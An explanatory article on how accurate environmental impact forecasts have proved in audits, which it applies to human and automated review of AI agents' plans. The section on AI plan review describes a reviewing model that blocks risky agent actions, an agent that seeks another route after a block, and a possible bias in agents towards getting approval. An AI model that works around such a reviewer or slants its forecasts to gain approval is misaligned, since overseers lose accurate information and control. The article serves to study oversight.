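# How accurate are consequence forecasts submitted for approval, and what that means for reviewing AI plans

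## What is a consequence forecast submitted for approval?

A consequence forecast is a statement of what a proposed action will cause, submitted to whoever decides whether the action may go ahead. Mining companies forecast effects on rivers, and road builders forecast noise. AI systems that act on computers now write forecasts too, when they present a plan and wait for a user to accept it. Most experience with these forecasts comes from environmental impact assessment (EIA), the legal process of predicting and reviewing a project's effects before a government permits it. The predictions appear in a document called the environmental impact statement (EIS). For about forty years, researchers have carried out audits, which compare the forecasts with what happened.

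The Black Butte copper mine in Montana is one example. Tintina, the company behind it, planned to pump groundwater out of the mine, treat it, and return it to the ground beside Sheep Creek. From July to September, the returned water may contain at most 0.097 milligrams of nitrogen per litre. The state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) had to judge whether the mine would keep to that limit. Its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2020) estimates that the treated water would contain 0.57 milligrams per litre, about six times the limit. Tintina therefore proposed to store the water in a pond each summer until the limit no longer applied. It would then mix the stored water with newly treated water, sample the mixture, and release it.

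Tintina is the proponent here, meaning the company, agency or AI agent that proposes an action and wants approval. DEQ is the reviewer, which examines the forecast before the decision. The pond is a mitigation, a safeguard that the proponent promises in order to reduce a predicted harm. The 0.57 milligram figure is the forecast before mitigation. The forecast after mitigation is that no water above the limit enters the ground in summer, assuming the pond, pipeline and pumps all work. The two forecasts can differ greatly. At nearby Coon Creek, the groundwater model predicted that the mine would take about 70 percent of the stream's base flow, the part that groundwater feeds. With water pumped in from a reservoir, the company expected to keep the flow within 15 percent of its monthly average.

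### The steps of an environmental impact assessment

Procedures differ between countries, but most begin with scoping, in which the agency decides which effects and alternatives to study. At Black Butte, DEQ compared three futures: no mine, the mine as Tintina proposed it, and a version in which the company would fill in more of the tunnels. If nobody raises an effect at this stage, it can easily become an omission, meaning an effect that occurs but that the forecast did not mention. Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel, two Montana state officials, describe an early omission in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the proceedings of a conference on following up such assessments. In 1853 the US Congress ordered surveys of possible railway routes to the Pacific. The reports compared gradients, snow depth, fuel and cost, but did not mention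 the near-extinction of the bison, which followed once the railway was built.

The next part is the baseline, a record of conditions before the project starts. Tintina began monitoring the streams in 2011, and by the end of 2017 the record covered flow at 11 sites and water quality at 14. Iron already exceeded the limit for aquatic life at most of the sites where samplers measured it, often during the spring runoff. Without those samples, someone might later blame the mine for metals that were already in the streams.

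The Stibnite gold mine in Idaho is another example, a current one with larger numbers. At one station on the river below the site, the arsenic concentration is 70.5 micrograms per litre, and the strictest applicable standard is 4.3. The company's contractor predicted that dust from the mine would raise the concentration to 70.7, according to Idaho DEQ's *Addendum to the Final Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026). The river fails the standard with or without the dust, so reviewers need the baseline to see that the dust would add 0.2.

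Forecasters usually make predictions by running a model. For a temporary heap of waste rock at Black Butte, Tintina's consultants combined laboratory tests of the rock with an estimate of how much rain would seep through it. Their main run gave 2,212 milligrams of sulfate per litre in the seepage. Doubling the amount of rock assumed to react with water raised the result to 3,811, and halving it lowered the result to 1,111. This kind of sensitivity analysis shows how much a forecast depends on one uncertain assumption, but not which value is right.

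What should a good prediction contain? Paul Culhane, who studied US statements for the Environment Canada volume, counted as a forecast any passage about the future consequences of the proposed action. The ideal he drew from the literature on assessment was much narrower:

- a number, in a technically suitable unit
- the population or resource affected
- the time at which the effect will occur
- an explicit statement of how significant the effect is
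- the probability that it will occur

The nitrogen forecast at Black Butte has a number, a unit, a place and a season, but no probability. It could still become an auditable forecast, meaning that it is specific enough, and there is enough data on the outcome, for someone to judge it right or wrong. A prediction that effects on water "will be minor" could not become auditable unless someone first defined "minor".

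Forecasts that state probabilities can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred effects a 20 percent chance, about twenty of them should occur. Even when a proponent offers no probability, a reviewer can start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. For the storage pond at Black Butte, that would be the share of comparable mines using the same method that kept their discharges within the limit.

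Mitigation is considered after the effects are predicted, and one calculation does not always cover both. At Stibnite, the model runs left out some of the safeguards the state required. Idaho DEQ treated the results as a cautious starting point and relied on treatment systems, operating rules and monitoring for the "reasonable assurance" the law requires. It also acknowledged that uncertainty grows the further ahead the projections go. Its conclusion that the water will meet the standards therefore rests partly on a judgement about safeguards the model left out.

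The agency then opens the forecast to review by other agencies and the public, and some countries add an independent review body. For the discharge permit at Black Butte, Montana DEQ gave notice in March 2019, took comments until late May, and answered the significant ones in its *Response to Comments* (2020). After the review, the agency makes its decision. Montana DEQ decided on Tintina's application for a mine operating permit in its *Black Butte Copper Project Record of Decision* (2020). Opponents sued and won in a district court. The Montana Supreme Court restored the permit by five votes to two in *Montana Trout Unlimited v. Montana Department of Environmental Quality* (2024), nine years after Tintina applied.

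Monitoring comes last, after the proponent has permission. No earlier stage can produce evidence on whether the forecast was right. If measurements at Stibnite show pollutants above the standards, Idaho can demand extra controls or a revised model.

### Who writes, who pays and who decides

Montana law requires the agency to write the environmental impact statement. The opening chapter of Montana DEQ's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* says the department had to prepare the document before acting on Tintina's applications. But most of the numbers came from the company, whose consultants collected the baseline data and built the models.

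US federal agencies often use a third-party contractor that the applicant pays and the agency directs. *Screening of Geochemistry Predictions for Effects on Wildlife* (Newell, 2018) is a memorandum by one such contractor for the Resolution copper mine in Arizona. It compares predicted concentrations with water standards, and its cover page reserves the decision for the responsible Forest Service officer. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the developer prepares and pays for the report, and a public authority decides. Under all these arrangements, the reviewer works largely with figures that the proponent produced or paid for.

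The reviewer also has a lot to read. *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch* (Bond, Retief and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that US statements averaged 700 pages, against a regulatory limit of 150, or 300 for unusually complex projects. British statements for offshore wind farms had reached almost 10,000 pages by 2013. Few people can read such a document in full, so the person who decides may miss an error that is visible in the text.

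### Origin and spread

The process began with the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969 and President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Thompson and Wetzel single out three of its requirements. Agencies must weigh environmental consequences alongside cost and engineering. They must consider alternatives, including doing nothing. They must also publish a draft and a final statement and take account of public comment.

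In the decade after the signing, 75 federal agencies wrote 10,475 statements, according to a count Culhane cites. More than two dozen US states copied the procedure, as did Canada and most members of the European Community. Retief, Bond and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)* that over 190 countries now have some form of EIA legislation.

### Plan review for AI agents

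An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on real systems. It may edit a company's software, send messages or delete files. In plan review, a reviewer examines an agent's proposed actions and their predicted effects before the agent is allowed to carry them out.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a plan mode that follows much the same sequence as an EIA. The user states the task, which corresponds to scoping. The agent then reads files and runs exploratory commands to establish a baseline, the current state of the software, and writes a plan. The program blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to skip permission checks. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can accept the plan and let the agent run with automatic checks, accept it but inspect each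 edit, or send the agent back to plan further. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and change it.

Much of the forecast in such a plan is implicit. A plan to delete an unused database table contains a prediction that nothing depends on the table. A promise to make a backup first is a mitigation that assumes someone can restore the backup. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, proposes a fuller standard, under which an agent should show users its plans and reasoning in enough depth for oversight. It also supposes that most users will expect the agent to understand the consequences of certain actions.

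Review can continue after the user has accepted the plan. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network, so each request is in effect a one-step plan. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. It blocks a long list of actions by default, including irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session and changing systems that customers are using. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, or at least the name of the rule, and looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

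The second model receives the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the commands' output so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the reviewer directly. The one exception is that before a command that would discard work the user has not yet saved to the project's history, Claude Code itself checks whether such work exists and passes the result to the reviewing model. This check resembles an independent baseline, because the reviewer does not have to rely on the agent's account of whether there is unsaved work.

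### Where the two settings are alike and where they differ

| Feature | Environmental impact assessment | AI plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Alike: the forecaster wants approval | The company needs the permit to build | Training pushes the agent to finish the task |
| Alike: the reviewer knows less | The company sampled the site and built the models | The agent has read files and outputs that the reviewer has not |
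| Alike: the decision precedes the evidence | Effects appear after the permit | Effects appear after the command runs |
| Different: speed | Years | Seconds to hours |
| Different: number of cases | About a thousand US federal statements a year in the 1970s | Up to hundreds of approvals a day for one user |
| Different: reversibility | Often poor, as with a dam or a tunnel | Anything from trivial to impossible |
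| Different: ease of logging | Requires years of field sampling | Software records each action as it happens |

The similarities are weaker than they look in the table. A mining company has money at stake, while an agent has only the tendencies its training gave it, and whether these bias its forecasts has to be measured. There is some reason to expect a bias towards approval, since OpenAI optimises the main agent in Codex, its programming product, to complete the user's task and has a separate agent judge risky requests. The user may also know things that the agent does not, such as which colleague relies on an old file. The environmental record is therefore evidence about forecasts from a party that wants approval, not a measurement of AI systems.

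The number of cases changes what a reviewer can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes developers who face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. They approve 97 percent of requests for a single action but reject 39 percent of whole plans. This gap does not prove carelessness, because most single requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex.

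The company addresses reversibility by grading harm from 0 to 10. An overwritten scratch file scores 0, rows deleted from a live database score 7, and the leak of a company's entire source code scores 10. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Plan review has its clearest advantage in logging. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex keeps transcripts of its automatic reviews on the user's machine by default, so anyone who wants to compare an agent's forecasts with its actions already has at least half of the material. The rest is harder to get, because a transcript that shows the agent deleted a file may not show that another team needed it a month later.

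## How much of a forecast can be checked afterwards?

Most environmental forecasts are never shown to be right or wrong. In a British audit of four large projects, researchers found 791 predictions but could check only 77 of them. The rest could not be checked for several reasons, only some of which were the forecasters' fault.

### How an audit works

Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson describe the British audit by a team at Aberdeen University in the Environment Canada volume. They distinguish it from other kinds of work that are also called audits. A regulator may audit a plant to check whether the owner installed the promised pollution controls, and a company may audit its own readiness for an accident. British Petroleum reviewed its sites about every three years, partly to check the original predictions, but many of its early assessments were not designed to make testable predictions.

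An auditor first has to decide what counts as a prediction. The Aberdeen team accepted only statements about a change in the natural environment. The concentration of a chemical in a plant's effluent did not count unless the writer also predicted its effect on the water outside. The team also left out social effects, the expected results of mitigation, and remarks about similar projects elsewhere that did not predict the same for the project under review. Culhane's definition was much broader, so counts from the two audits are hard to compare.

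The team then sorted the predictions by subject and by how sure the writer sounded. To judge how sure the writer sounded, they ranked common expressions using the Delphi method, in which a panel usually revises its judgements over several rounds. They counted "will" and "would" as certainty, "should" and "likely" as high probability, and "could", "might" and "perhaps" as low probability.

They next set aside predictions that no evidence could settle. One was that a major oil spill would have "potentially disastrous effects on fish spawning areas". Another was that the likelihood of objectionable odours reaching local people was "small". Neither gives an area, a period or a size of effect, so an auditor cannot say what would prove it wrong.

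For each remaining prediction, the team asked whether its conditions had been met and, if so, whether the predicted effect had followed. Local experts supplied most of the answers. Where an expert relied on an impression rather than monitoring data, the team looked for other views. The team analysed raw measurements only at Redcar, a steelworks, so many of the verdicts are informed judgements rather than statistical test results.

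The auditor also has to work out whether the project caused the change. A river may be dirtier after a mine opens because of the mine or because the year was wet. Peter Duinker, another contributor to the volume, defines an impact as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. Nobody can directly measure what would have happened, so Clark and his co-authors recommend pairs of monitoring stations, one where the forecaster expects an effect and one where they expect none, both running before construction starts. But the forecast determines where the stations go, so if pollution expected in one bay drifts into the next, the instruments may record very little and an auditor may wrongly conclude that the project did no harm.

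Finally, the auditor rates how well the forecast matches the outcome. Culhane had hoped to do this statistically, by comparing trends before and after each project and pooling all the projects in one model. But the 239 impacts his team followed up involved 103 kinds of effect and 53 units of measurement, and few of the forecasts described a trend. The team therefore rated each case by hand for direction, closeness, and whether the outcome was better or worse than the forecast.

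Some of these ratings allowed for small errors. In Massachusetts, the US Army Corps of Engineers promised that underwater blasting would shake the nearest building on shore by no more than 0.5 inches per second. In 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23, but one of them was 0.53, about the same as the 0.52 produced by a small child jumping on a carpeted floor in the same house. Culhane rounded the excess down and rated the forecast "close".

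Other ratings depended on definitions. In 1975 the National Park Service proposed designating 115,807 acres of Grand Teton as wilderness. It managed a slightly larger area as wilderness from 1976, but Congress had still not made the designation by the time of the audit. The team classified the forecast as complex, but basically accurate.

### What happened to 791 predictions

The Aberdeen team applied its method to the Scottish oil terminals at Sullom Voe and Flotta, the Redcar steelworks and the Cow Green reservoir.

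| | Sullom Voe | Flotta | Redcar | Cow Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions found | 52 | 459 | 220 | 60 | 791 |
| Lost: wording too vague | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Lost: project design changed | 0 | 6 | 160 | 18 | 184 |
| Lost: conditions never arose | 6 | 395 | 0 | 6 | 407 |
| Lost: no usable data on the outcome | 8 | 36 | 36 | 7 | 87 |
| Audited | 27 | 17 | 21 | 29 | 94 |
| Audited with a firm result | 27 | 12 | 11 | 27 | 77 |

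The largest loss was at Flotta, where 395 of the 459 predictions could not be checked because they depended on conditions that never arose. Most of these described how spilled oil would behave under particular combinations of wind and other circumstances. Forecasts about accidents can therefore go unchecked for the whole life of a project, even though an accident may be what a reviewer most wants to know about. Checking the spill forecasts would require evidence from spills at other sites.

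At Redcar, 160 of the 220 predictions lapsed because the design changed. The forecasters had calculated air pollution for one version of the steelworks, and the company built another. If a chimney is taller or stands somewhere else, the old figures no longer apply. No predictions lapsed this way at Sullom Voe, partly because the authors wrote the statement while engineers were still designing and building the terminal, so they could include the changes.

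The team audited 12 percent of the predictions overall. That figure depends heavily on Flotta and Redcar, where calculation methods produced a separate prediction for each location or set of conditions. If a single model generates hundreds of predictions, one design change can remove most of them from the audit. At Sullom Voe and Cow Green together, the team audited half of the predictions (56 of 112).

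Even half may be higher than usual, because the team chose projects that appeared to have good data from before and after construction. Sullom Voe and Cow Green had the most intensive monitoring of the four. Cow Green had no formal environmental assessment. The researchers took most of its predictions from transcripts of parliamentary committee hearings, and none of them was too vague to audit.

Missing data is the loss that better planning could most easily have prevented. After the team removed the predictions with vague wording, superseded designs or conditions that never arose, 181 remained, and 87 of these had no usable outcome data. Often somebody was monitoring, but the measurements could not be used to test the prediction. For example, the Redcar predictions concerned pollution from the steelworks alone, but the instruments measured pollution from all sources combined. A later audit,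 *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance* (Morrison-Saunders, 1996), examined 340 predictions for six projects in Western Australia and also lacked outcome information, for 18 percent of them.

The Aberdeen researchers removed only 19 of the 791 predictions for vague wording. That number probably understates the problem, because they made assumptions about what unclear predictions meant and asked the original writers where they could. Many predictions also gave no date, so an effect that had not appeared by the time of the audit might still have appeared later.

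### What US forecasts looked like

Culhane measured vagueness more directly. He randomly sampled 150 US statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 of them for fieldwork, partly by location to limit travel costs. These 29 covered dams, highways, public lands, buildings and energy projects, and contained 1,105 forecasts.

Of the forecasts examined, 65 percent were purely verbal, and another 11 percent predicted no impact. Fewer than a quarter contained numbers, and only 21 described how a quantity would change over time. More than half had no unit of measurement. Only one gave a numerical probability. In 87 percent of cases, readers had to infer how likely the effect was from words such as "will" or "could". When writers graded the significance of an effect, they called it insignificant about seven times as often as moderate or high.

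Culhane also counted the weak features in each forecast, such as a missing unit or an unclear direction of change. The average forecast had 2.4, and only 14 percent had none. These counts involve some judgement, and when one investigator recoded 288 of the forecasts, 11.5 percent of the codes differed. Errors of that size would not change the overall findings.

Some verbal forecasts are easy to check. About a fifth of those in the sample concerned mitigation, where an auditor often only has to find out whether the agency did what it promised. To check forecasts of other effects, the auditors needed measurements, which were scarce. The field teams found adequate numerical data for 53 percent of the 239 impacts they followed up. For the rest, they relied on interviews, documents or a simple record of whether something had been done. They obtained only nine sets of numerical data on biological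 effects. Culhane concluded that the agencies did not know enough about the consequences of their own projects.

### How a vague forecast avoids being wrong

One of the 29 statements concerned Shepard Park, a high-rise and mid-rise housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had to consider whether the new residents would overcrowd the schools. Enrolment in the city was falling, so in 1977 HUD forecast that the school system had "sufficient capacity to handle additional students".

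Culhane obtained enrolment figures showing that the local school had about 300 pupils in 1977–78, down from almost 600 in 1970–71. The forecast would therefore have been correct whether the development reduced enrolment, left it unchanged or doubled it. Enrolment stopped falling in autumn 1978, before the first residents moved in. When the buildings opened, they contained homes for senior citizens and luxury apartments with relatively few children.

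If HUD had instead forecast that the development would add no more than 50 pupils by 1982, some results could have shown the forecast to be wrong, although an auditor would still have had to separate the new residents' children from everyone else's. Almost no result could have contradicted the forecast as it was actually worded. Culhane rated the impact as "within range" of a vague forecast. That category included 64 of the 239 impacts, one fewer than the category for close matches, so any accuracy rate from this audit depends heavily on whether those 64 count as successes.

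Yet Culhane did not think the forecast was bad. HUD had looked at the enrolment trend and drawn a sensible conclusion, and a more exact number might not have changed anybody's decision. Auditors disagreed about whether that was good enough.

### Should forecasts be numerical?

In his chapter "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!", Duinker argues that environmental forecasts should give numbers that can be checked later, as financial forecasts do. He says no manager would accept a forecast that one option will cost "only slightly more" than another. Financial forecasts are often badly wrong, but anybody can compare them with the final bill, which gives forecasters a chance to improve.

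His main example is deer in New Brunswick. It was generally believed that they needed mature spruce and fir for winter shelter, so the province required logging companies to keep 60 to 70 percent of each wintering area under suitable trees and limited each cut there to 10 hectares. The companies could calculate what these rules cost them, but nobody had forecast how the deer population would respond. So nobody knew whether the rules helped the deer, and the companies had little reason to do more than comply.

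If managers had a forecast of deer numbers under each logging plan, they could weigh deer against timber revenue before deciding. They could later count the deer to test the theory about winter shelter. Duinker even hopes for a large error, because it would force people to re-examine their assumptions, whereas a forecast can be correct by luck.

Culhane disagrees about the purpose of the statements. He argues that Congress required thousands of them to make agencies think before they acted and expose their plans to outside scrutiny, not so that "number-crunching evaluators could test nice data". He believes this scrutiny has been valuable largely regardless of how many numbers the statements contain. He does concede to Duinker that a forecast that is wrong or impossible to quantify doesn't help calculate whether a project's benefits exceed its harms.

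The Western Australian audit offers some support for Culhane. Morrison-Saunders argues that accuracy can be a misleading measure, because a forecaster might be right about many minor effects and miss a single irreversible one. He therefore also recorded what managers did. Of the 75 impacts he found, 31 needed a response, and managers responded to 28. Forecasters had predicted 18 of those 28 impacts inaccurately or had not expected them. These are preliminary results from six projects, and they do not show how managers would have behaved without an assessment.

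One of the projects was a dam on a seasonal brook, where lampreys swim upstream to spawn. The forecasters predicted that the fish would get past the dam by travelling over land, but the shape of the wall and the earthworks around it obstructed them. The assessment was still useful despite this error. The managers saw the migration fail, smoothed the sharp corners, filled the cracks and put up mesh to guide the fish, and later monitoring found that these changes had worked.

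But the lamprey forecast was also testable, although it contained no number, because the fish would either get past the dam or not. The Redcar predictions were full of numbers, yet most of them became untestable. For an audit, whether a forecast is quantitative matters less than whether the forecaster says what observation would show it to be wrong and somebody then looks for that observation. Numbers often help the forecaster specify what to look for, which is a good reason to ask for them.

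Precise forecasts probably also help the kind of scrutiny that Culhane values. Outsiders can challenge a predicted nitrogen concentration in a stream by questioning the data or running another model, but a claim that the effects will be minor is much harder to challenge.

### How statements express uncertainty now

The statements that Culhane and the Aberdeen team read are about fifty years old, and forecasters have much better models today. Studies of more recent statements suggest that the wording has improved less than the models. In *Analysis of uncertainty consideration in environmental assessment* (2016), Lees, Jaeger and colleagues examined 12 Canadian assessments from 1995 to 2012. They focused on the sections about safeguards and follow-up monitoring, where writers have the most reason to discuss how outcomes might differ from the forecast.

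The documents for the 12 projects contained 151 acknowledgements of uncertainty, none of which discussed it in depth. Three projects had no acknowledgements. The writers never explored an uncertainty through worst-case outcomes or probabilities. The four projects that went before an independent panel accounted for 124 of the 151 acknowledgements. The companies behind those projects were not necessarily more candid, because the count includes the panels' own reports and the projects tended to be more complex.

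Words such as "may", "could" and "as needed" appeared throughout the documents, and Lees and colleagues could not tell whether writers were using them to disclose gaps in knowledge or to hide them. In some places the writers explained the uncertainty away. For the Aquarius gold mine in Ontario, they predicted no environmental effects even if a wetland restoration failed, because a wetland would eventually develop there by itself. As at Shepard Park, it is hard to think of an outcome that would contradict this prediction, since the writers did not say how long "eventually" might be.

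All 12 assessments included promises to collect more information after approval, but in almost every case the reader could not tell which uncertainty the monitoring was supposed to resolve. The documents did not cover when monitoring would start, who would be responsible or what result would trigger action. The researchers even had trouble obtaining the assessments, which are public in principle, and nobody can audit a forecast without a copy of it.

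Larsen (2021), in *Inclusion of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Assessment in Greenland*, found much the same in reports on two mines and an airport. The three reports contained 15 explicit acknowledgements of uncertainty in total, none of them in the report on a ruby mine. Indirect hedges were too numerous to count. In the ruby mine report, for instance, the buildings and roads "seemed" able to avoid the area's cultural heritage sites, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone had checked.

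Hedged wording also affects promises of mitigation, which should be among the easiest forecasts to audit. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined about ten recent statements from each of seven jurisdictions, including California, Brazil and New Zealand. Some safeguards came with phrases such as "where feasible" or "to the extent possible". If the company leaves out such a safeguard, it can say that it was not feasible, and an auditor may be unable to tell whether the company broke its promise. The statements also often described safeguards as effective without a clear justification. Judgements about whether an effect was significant rested overwhelmingly on professional opinion, with little explanation of the reasoning.

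Some forecasters may write like this because they don't notice the uncertainty. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, also suspects that they want to appear confident and avoid challenge. In *Addressing Uncertainty in EIA Practice*, a presentation for EIANZ, Gronow, Ketelby and colleagues draw on earlier research to spread the responsibility more widely. They say that proponents hate to appear uncertain, decision-makers demand certainty, and scientists learn to be "certain or silent". They add that there is almost no follow-up, so a forecaster who sounds too confident is unlikely to be found out.

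The most recent large study comes from Sri Lanka. *Assessing the Assessments* (Abeyanayake, 2026) reviewed how 250 reports from three decades dealt with social effects, such as a project's effects on nearby communities. The reports gave no magnitude, time or indication of reversibility for most of the effects, and their methods were often unexplained. Reporting has improved in most respects over the years.

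Part of the variation depends on what the authorities ask for. Before each assessment, the Sri Lankan agency that will decide on the project issues terms of reference, which set out what the report must contain. Abeyanayake found that these requirements influence the quality of the reports, but that they differ between agencies, and even between projects at the same agency.

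## How often were the predictions right?

Auditors of environmental forecasts have published accuracy rates from under 50 percent to nearly 80 percent, and much of the spread comes from how they counted successes. Culhane's audit of US environmental impact statements, in the Environment Canada volume, supports a rate of 29, 64 or 94 percent, depending on which of its 239 outcomes count as successes.

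### What the main audits found

Culhane grouped his team's ratings into four ranks, with 4 the most accurate.

| Rank | Outcomes in it | Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Close to the forecast (65); complex but arguably accurate (4) | 69 |
| 3 | Within the range of a vague forecast (64); no clear effect, and the statement predicted none (12); obvious result of building the project (5); not yet occurred (4) | 85 |
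| 2 | Smaller than forecast (25); no clear effect, although the statement predicted one (18); larger than forecast (10); other (12) | 65 |
| 1 | Inconsistent with the forecast (15); harm that the statement missed or badly understated (5) | 20 |

One of the 15 inconsistent forecasts concerned Newington Forest, a housing development in Virginia just north of a firing range. In its 1977 statement, HUD said there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting the range. In April 1983, a few dozen bullets fired by a group of military police hit several houses and yards.

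Rank 3 is harder to interpret, because most of it consists of vague forecasts like the one about school places at Shepard Park. Culhane also used this rank for effects that had not yet occurred, because he thought the auditor had to prove a forecast wrong. He concluded that the forecasts were "not inaccurate", a deliberate double negative. Few were demonstrably wrong, but he considered only about a third tolerably accurate.

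The Aberdeen team classed predictions as either accurate or inaccurate. Of the 77 predictions with a firm result, 44 were accurate, or 57 percent. The Sullom Voe oil terminal had the highest share of accurate predictions, with 18 of 27, and the Redcar steelworks had the lowest, with 5 of 11. For the Cow Green reservoir, which never had a formal assessment, 14 of 27 predictions were accurate, compared with 30 of 50 for the three projects with impact statements. With so few predictions, that gap of eight percentage points could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that the predictions in the impact statements were no more accurate than those for the reservoir.

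They had also hoped to find out which forecasting techniques worked best, but none of the predictions they could check came from an identifiable technique. They did identify one technique, at Redcar, but could not check its predictions. The 57 percent therefore mostly measures expert judgement in the 1960s and 1970s, and is weak evidence of how accurate today's forecasting models are.

Ralf Buckley's Australian audit, published in 1991, put the average accuracy of quantified, testable predictions at 44 percent, give or take 5. *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that the predictions were less than 50 percent accurate. Readers could easily take this to mean that more than half of them were wrong, but the figure is an average accuracy, not the share of predictions that were right.

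Average accuracy is the mean of the scores given to individual predictions. One simple way to score a prediction is to divide the smaller of the predicted and actual values by the larger. If a mine emits 100 tonnes of dust, a forecast of 50 tonnes scores 50 percent, and so does a forecast of 200 tonnes. An average of 44 percent could mean either that nearly all the forecasts were off by a factor of about two, or that some were almost perfect and others were useless.

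A later British audit covered 28 projects that had received planning permission. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) examined 865 predictions using site visits, interviews and documents. Of the 488 that could be audited, 383 were judged accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. The 79 percent success rate it reports is the highest of the main audits.

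In Western Australia, Morrison-Saunders started instead from 75 impacts that had occurred at six projects and checked whether anyone had predicted them. Forecasters had predicted 57 percent of the impacts accurately and 29 percent inaccurately, and had not expected the remaining 14 percent. An earlier audit of artificial waterways in the same state, *Environmental auditing* (Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders, 1992), also found the accuracy encouraging, although the researchers could not follow up many of the predictions because monitoring data were missing.

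### Why the headline figures disagree

The table below uses only the auditors' verdicts. The figures within each audit vary depending on what counts as a success or which predictions are included in the denominator.

| Audit | What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culhane | Rank 4 | All 239 impacts | 29% |
| Culhane | Ranks 3 and 4 | All 239 impacts | 64% |
| Culhane | Everything except the 15 inconsistent outcomes | All 239 impacts | 94% |
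| Culhane | Rank 4 | 154 impacts, without rank 3 | 45% |
| Aberdeen | Accurate | 77 with a firm result | 57% |
| Aberdeen | Accurate | All 791 predictions | 6% |
| Wood and colleagues | Accurate or nearly accurate | 488 auditable predictions | 79% |
| Wood and colleagues | Accurate or nearly accurate | All 865 predictions | 44% |

Culhane's team could positively confirm 29 percent of the forecasts in its audit, and 94 percent were not flatly contradicted by the outcome. The higher figure is a poor measure of success because it includes the 64 vague forecasts and even five harms that the statements missed or badly understated. If the vague and trivial cases of rank 3 are set aside as neither right nor wrong, the rate is 45 percent, which is probably the fairest single summary of his data.

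The UK figure drops from 79 to 44 percent if the 377 unauditable predictions are all counted as wrong, and rises to 88 percent (760 out of 865) if they are all counted as right. The lower figure is too low, since some of them must have come true. If the auditors' verdicts are correct, the true rate for the whole set lies between 44 and 88 percent. The same calculation for the Aberdeen audit gives a range from 6 to 96 percent, which is almost no information about the 791 predictions as a group.

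A narrower range requires assuming that the predictions nobody could check were about as accurate as the ones somebody could. The checkable predictions may have been better, because a forecaster who knows little about an effect may describe it vaguely, and a company is more likely to monitor effects it understands. But they could also have been worse, because an unexpected problem is more likely to be measured. Neither British audit can show whether the assumption holds.

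Matching percentages can also mislead because they may measure different things. Buckley's result and the lower UK figure are both 44 percent, but Buckley's is the average closeness of predictions to actual outcomes, while the UK figure is a share of predictions. The Aberdeen and Western Australian aud  results are both 57 percent, but one team counted predictions and the other counted impacts.

Whether a study counts predictions or impacts determines which mistakes affect its rate. The Aberdeen rate, which counts predictions, falls if a forecaster predicts a fish kill that never happens, but not if fish die and nobody predicted it. Morrison-Saunders's rate counts impacts, so only the unpredicted fish kill lowers it. A proponent could do well on his measure by predicting every conceivable harm, and on the Aberdeen measure by making only a few safe predictions.

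Successful precautions complicate the count further. Of the 340 predictions Morrison-Saunders recorded, 150 had no corresponding impact. For about a third of those, managers had taken action that avoided the impact. An auditor who compared only predictions with outcomes might count these useful warnings as false alarms.

The pass mark matters even when everybody agrees on the measurements. Road traffic is a good example, because forecasts and outcomes are both vehicle counts. *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* compares forecasts with counts for 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. On average, the measured traffic differed from the forecast by 17 percent. A National Academies presentation applies three tests to this body of work:

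- 47 percent of the forecasts missed by less than the error one would expect in traffic counts.
- 84 percent stayed within an engineering guideline for how far a traffic model should stray from counts in its starting year.
- 95 percent were accurate to within half a lane of traffic.

The half-lane test may be a reasonable choice for an agency deciding how many lanes to build, but it would be a poor one for predicting noise beside a quiet road, where a small absolute error in traffic volume can be a large percentage of the total.

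### What forecasters predicted well and badly

Culhane's ratings differ less between subjects than one might expect. On his four-point scale, forecasts about the physical environment averaged 2.83 and forecasts about plants and animals 2.82. Social forecasts did slightly better, at 3.00, and economic ones worse, at 2.51. He considered the economic gap fairly small compared with the spread of the ratings. The gap is wider at the top rank, which 10 of the 65 economic forecasts (15%) reached, compared with 59 of the other 174 (34%).

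Two of the Army Corps of Engineers' projects suggest why. At Paint Creek Dam in Ohio, the Corps predicted that in warm months the reservoir would separate into layers, with a warm upper layer 10 to 20 feet deep and no oxygen in the deep water. The Corps took measurements roughly monthly from 1975 onwards and found that this happened, though the upper layer was usually closer to 10 feet deep. Warm reservoirs commonly behave this way, and the physics is the same in each.

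The Corps's main purpose in the harbour near Boston where it had blasted rock was economic. It expected deeper tankers to use the new channel and carry the same cargo in fewer trips, which was central to the calculation that justified the project. From 1969 to 1975, between 30 and 50 ships with a draft of at least 30 feet entered the harbour each year. After the Corps finished the channel in 1977, the number fell to between 15 and 25. The power station that had been the main customer for these ships had closed at about the same time.

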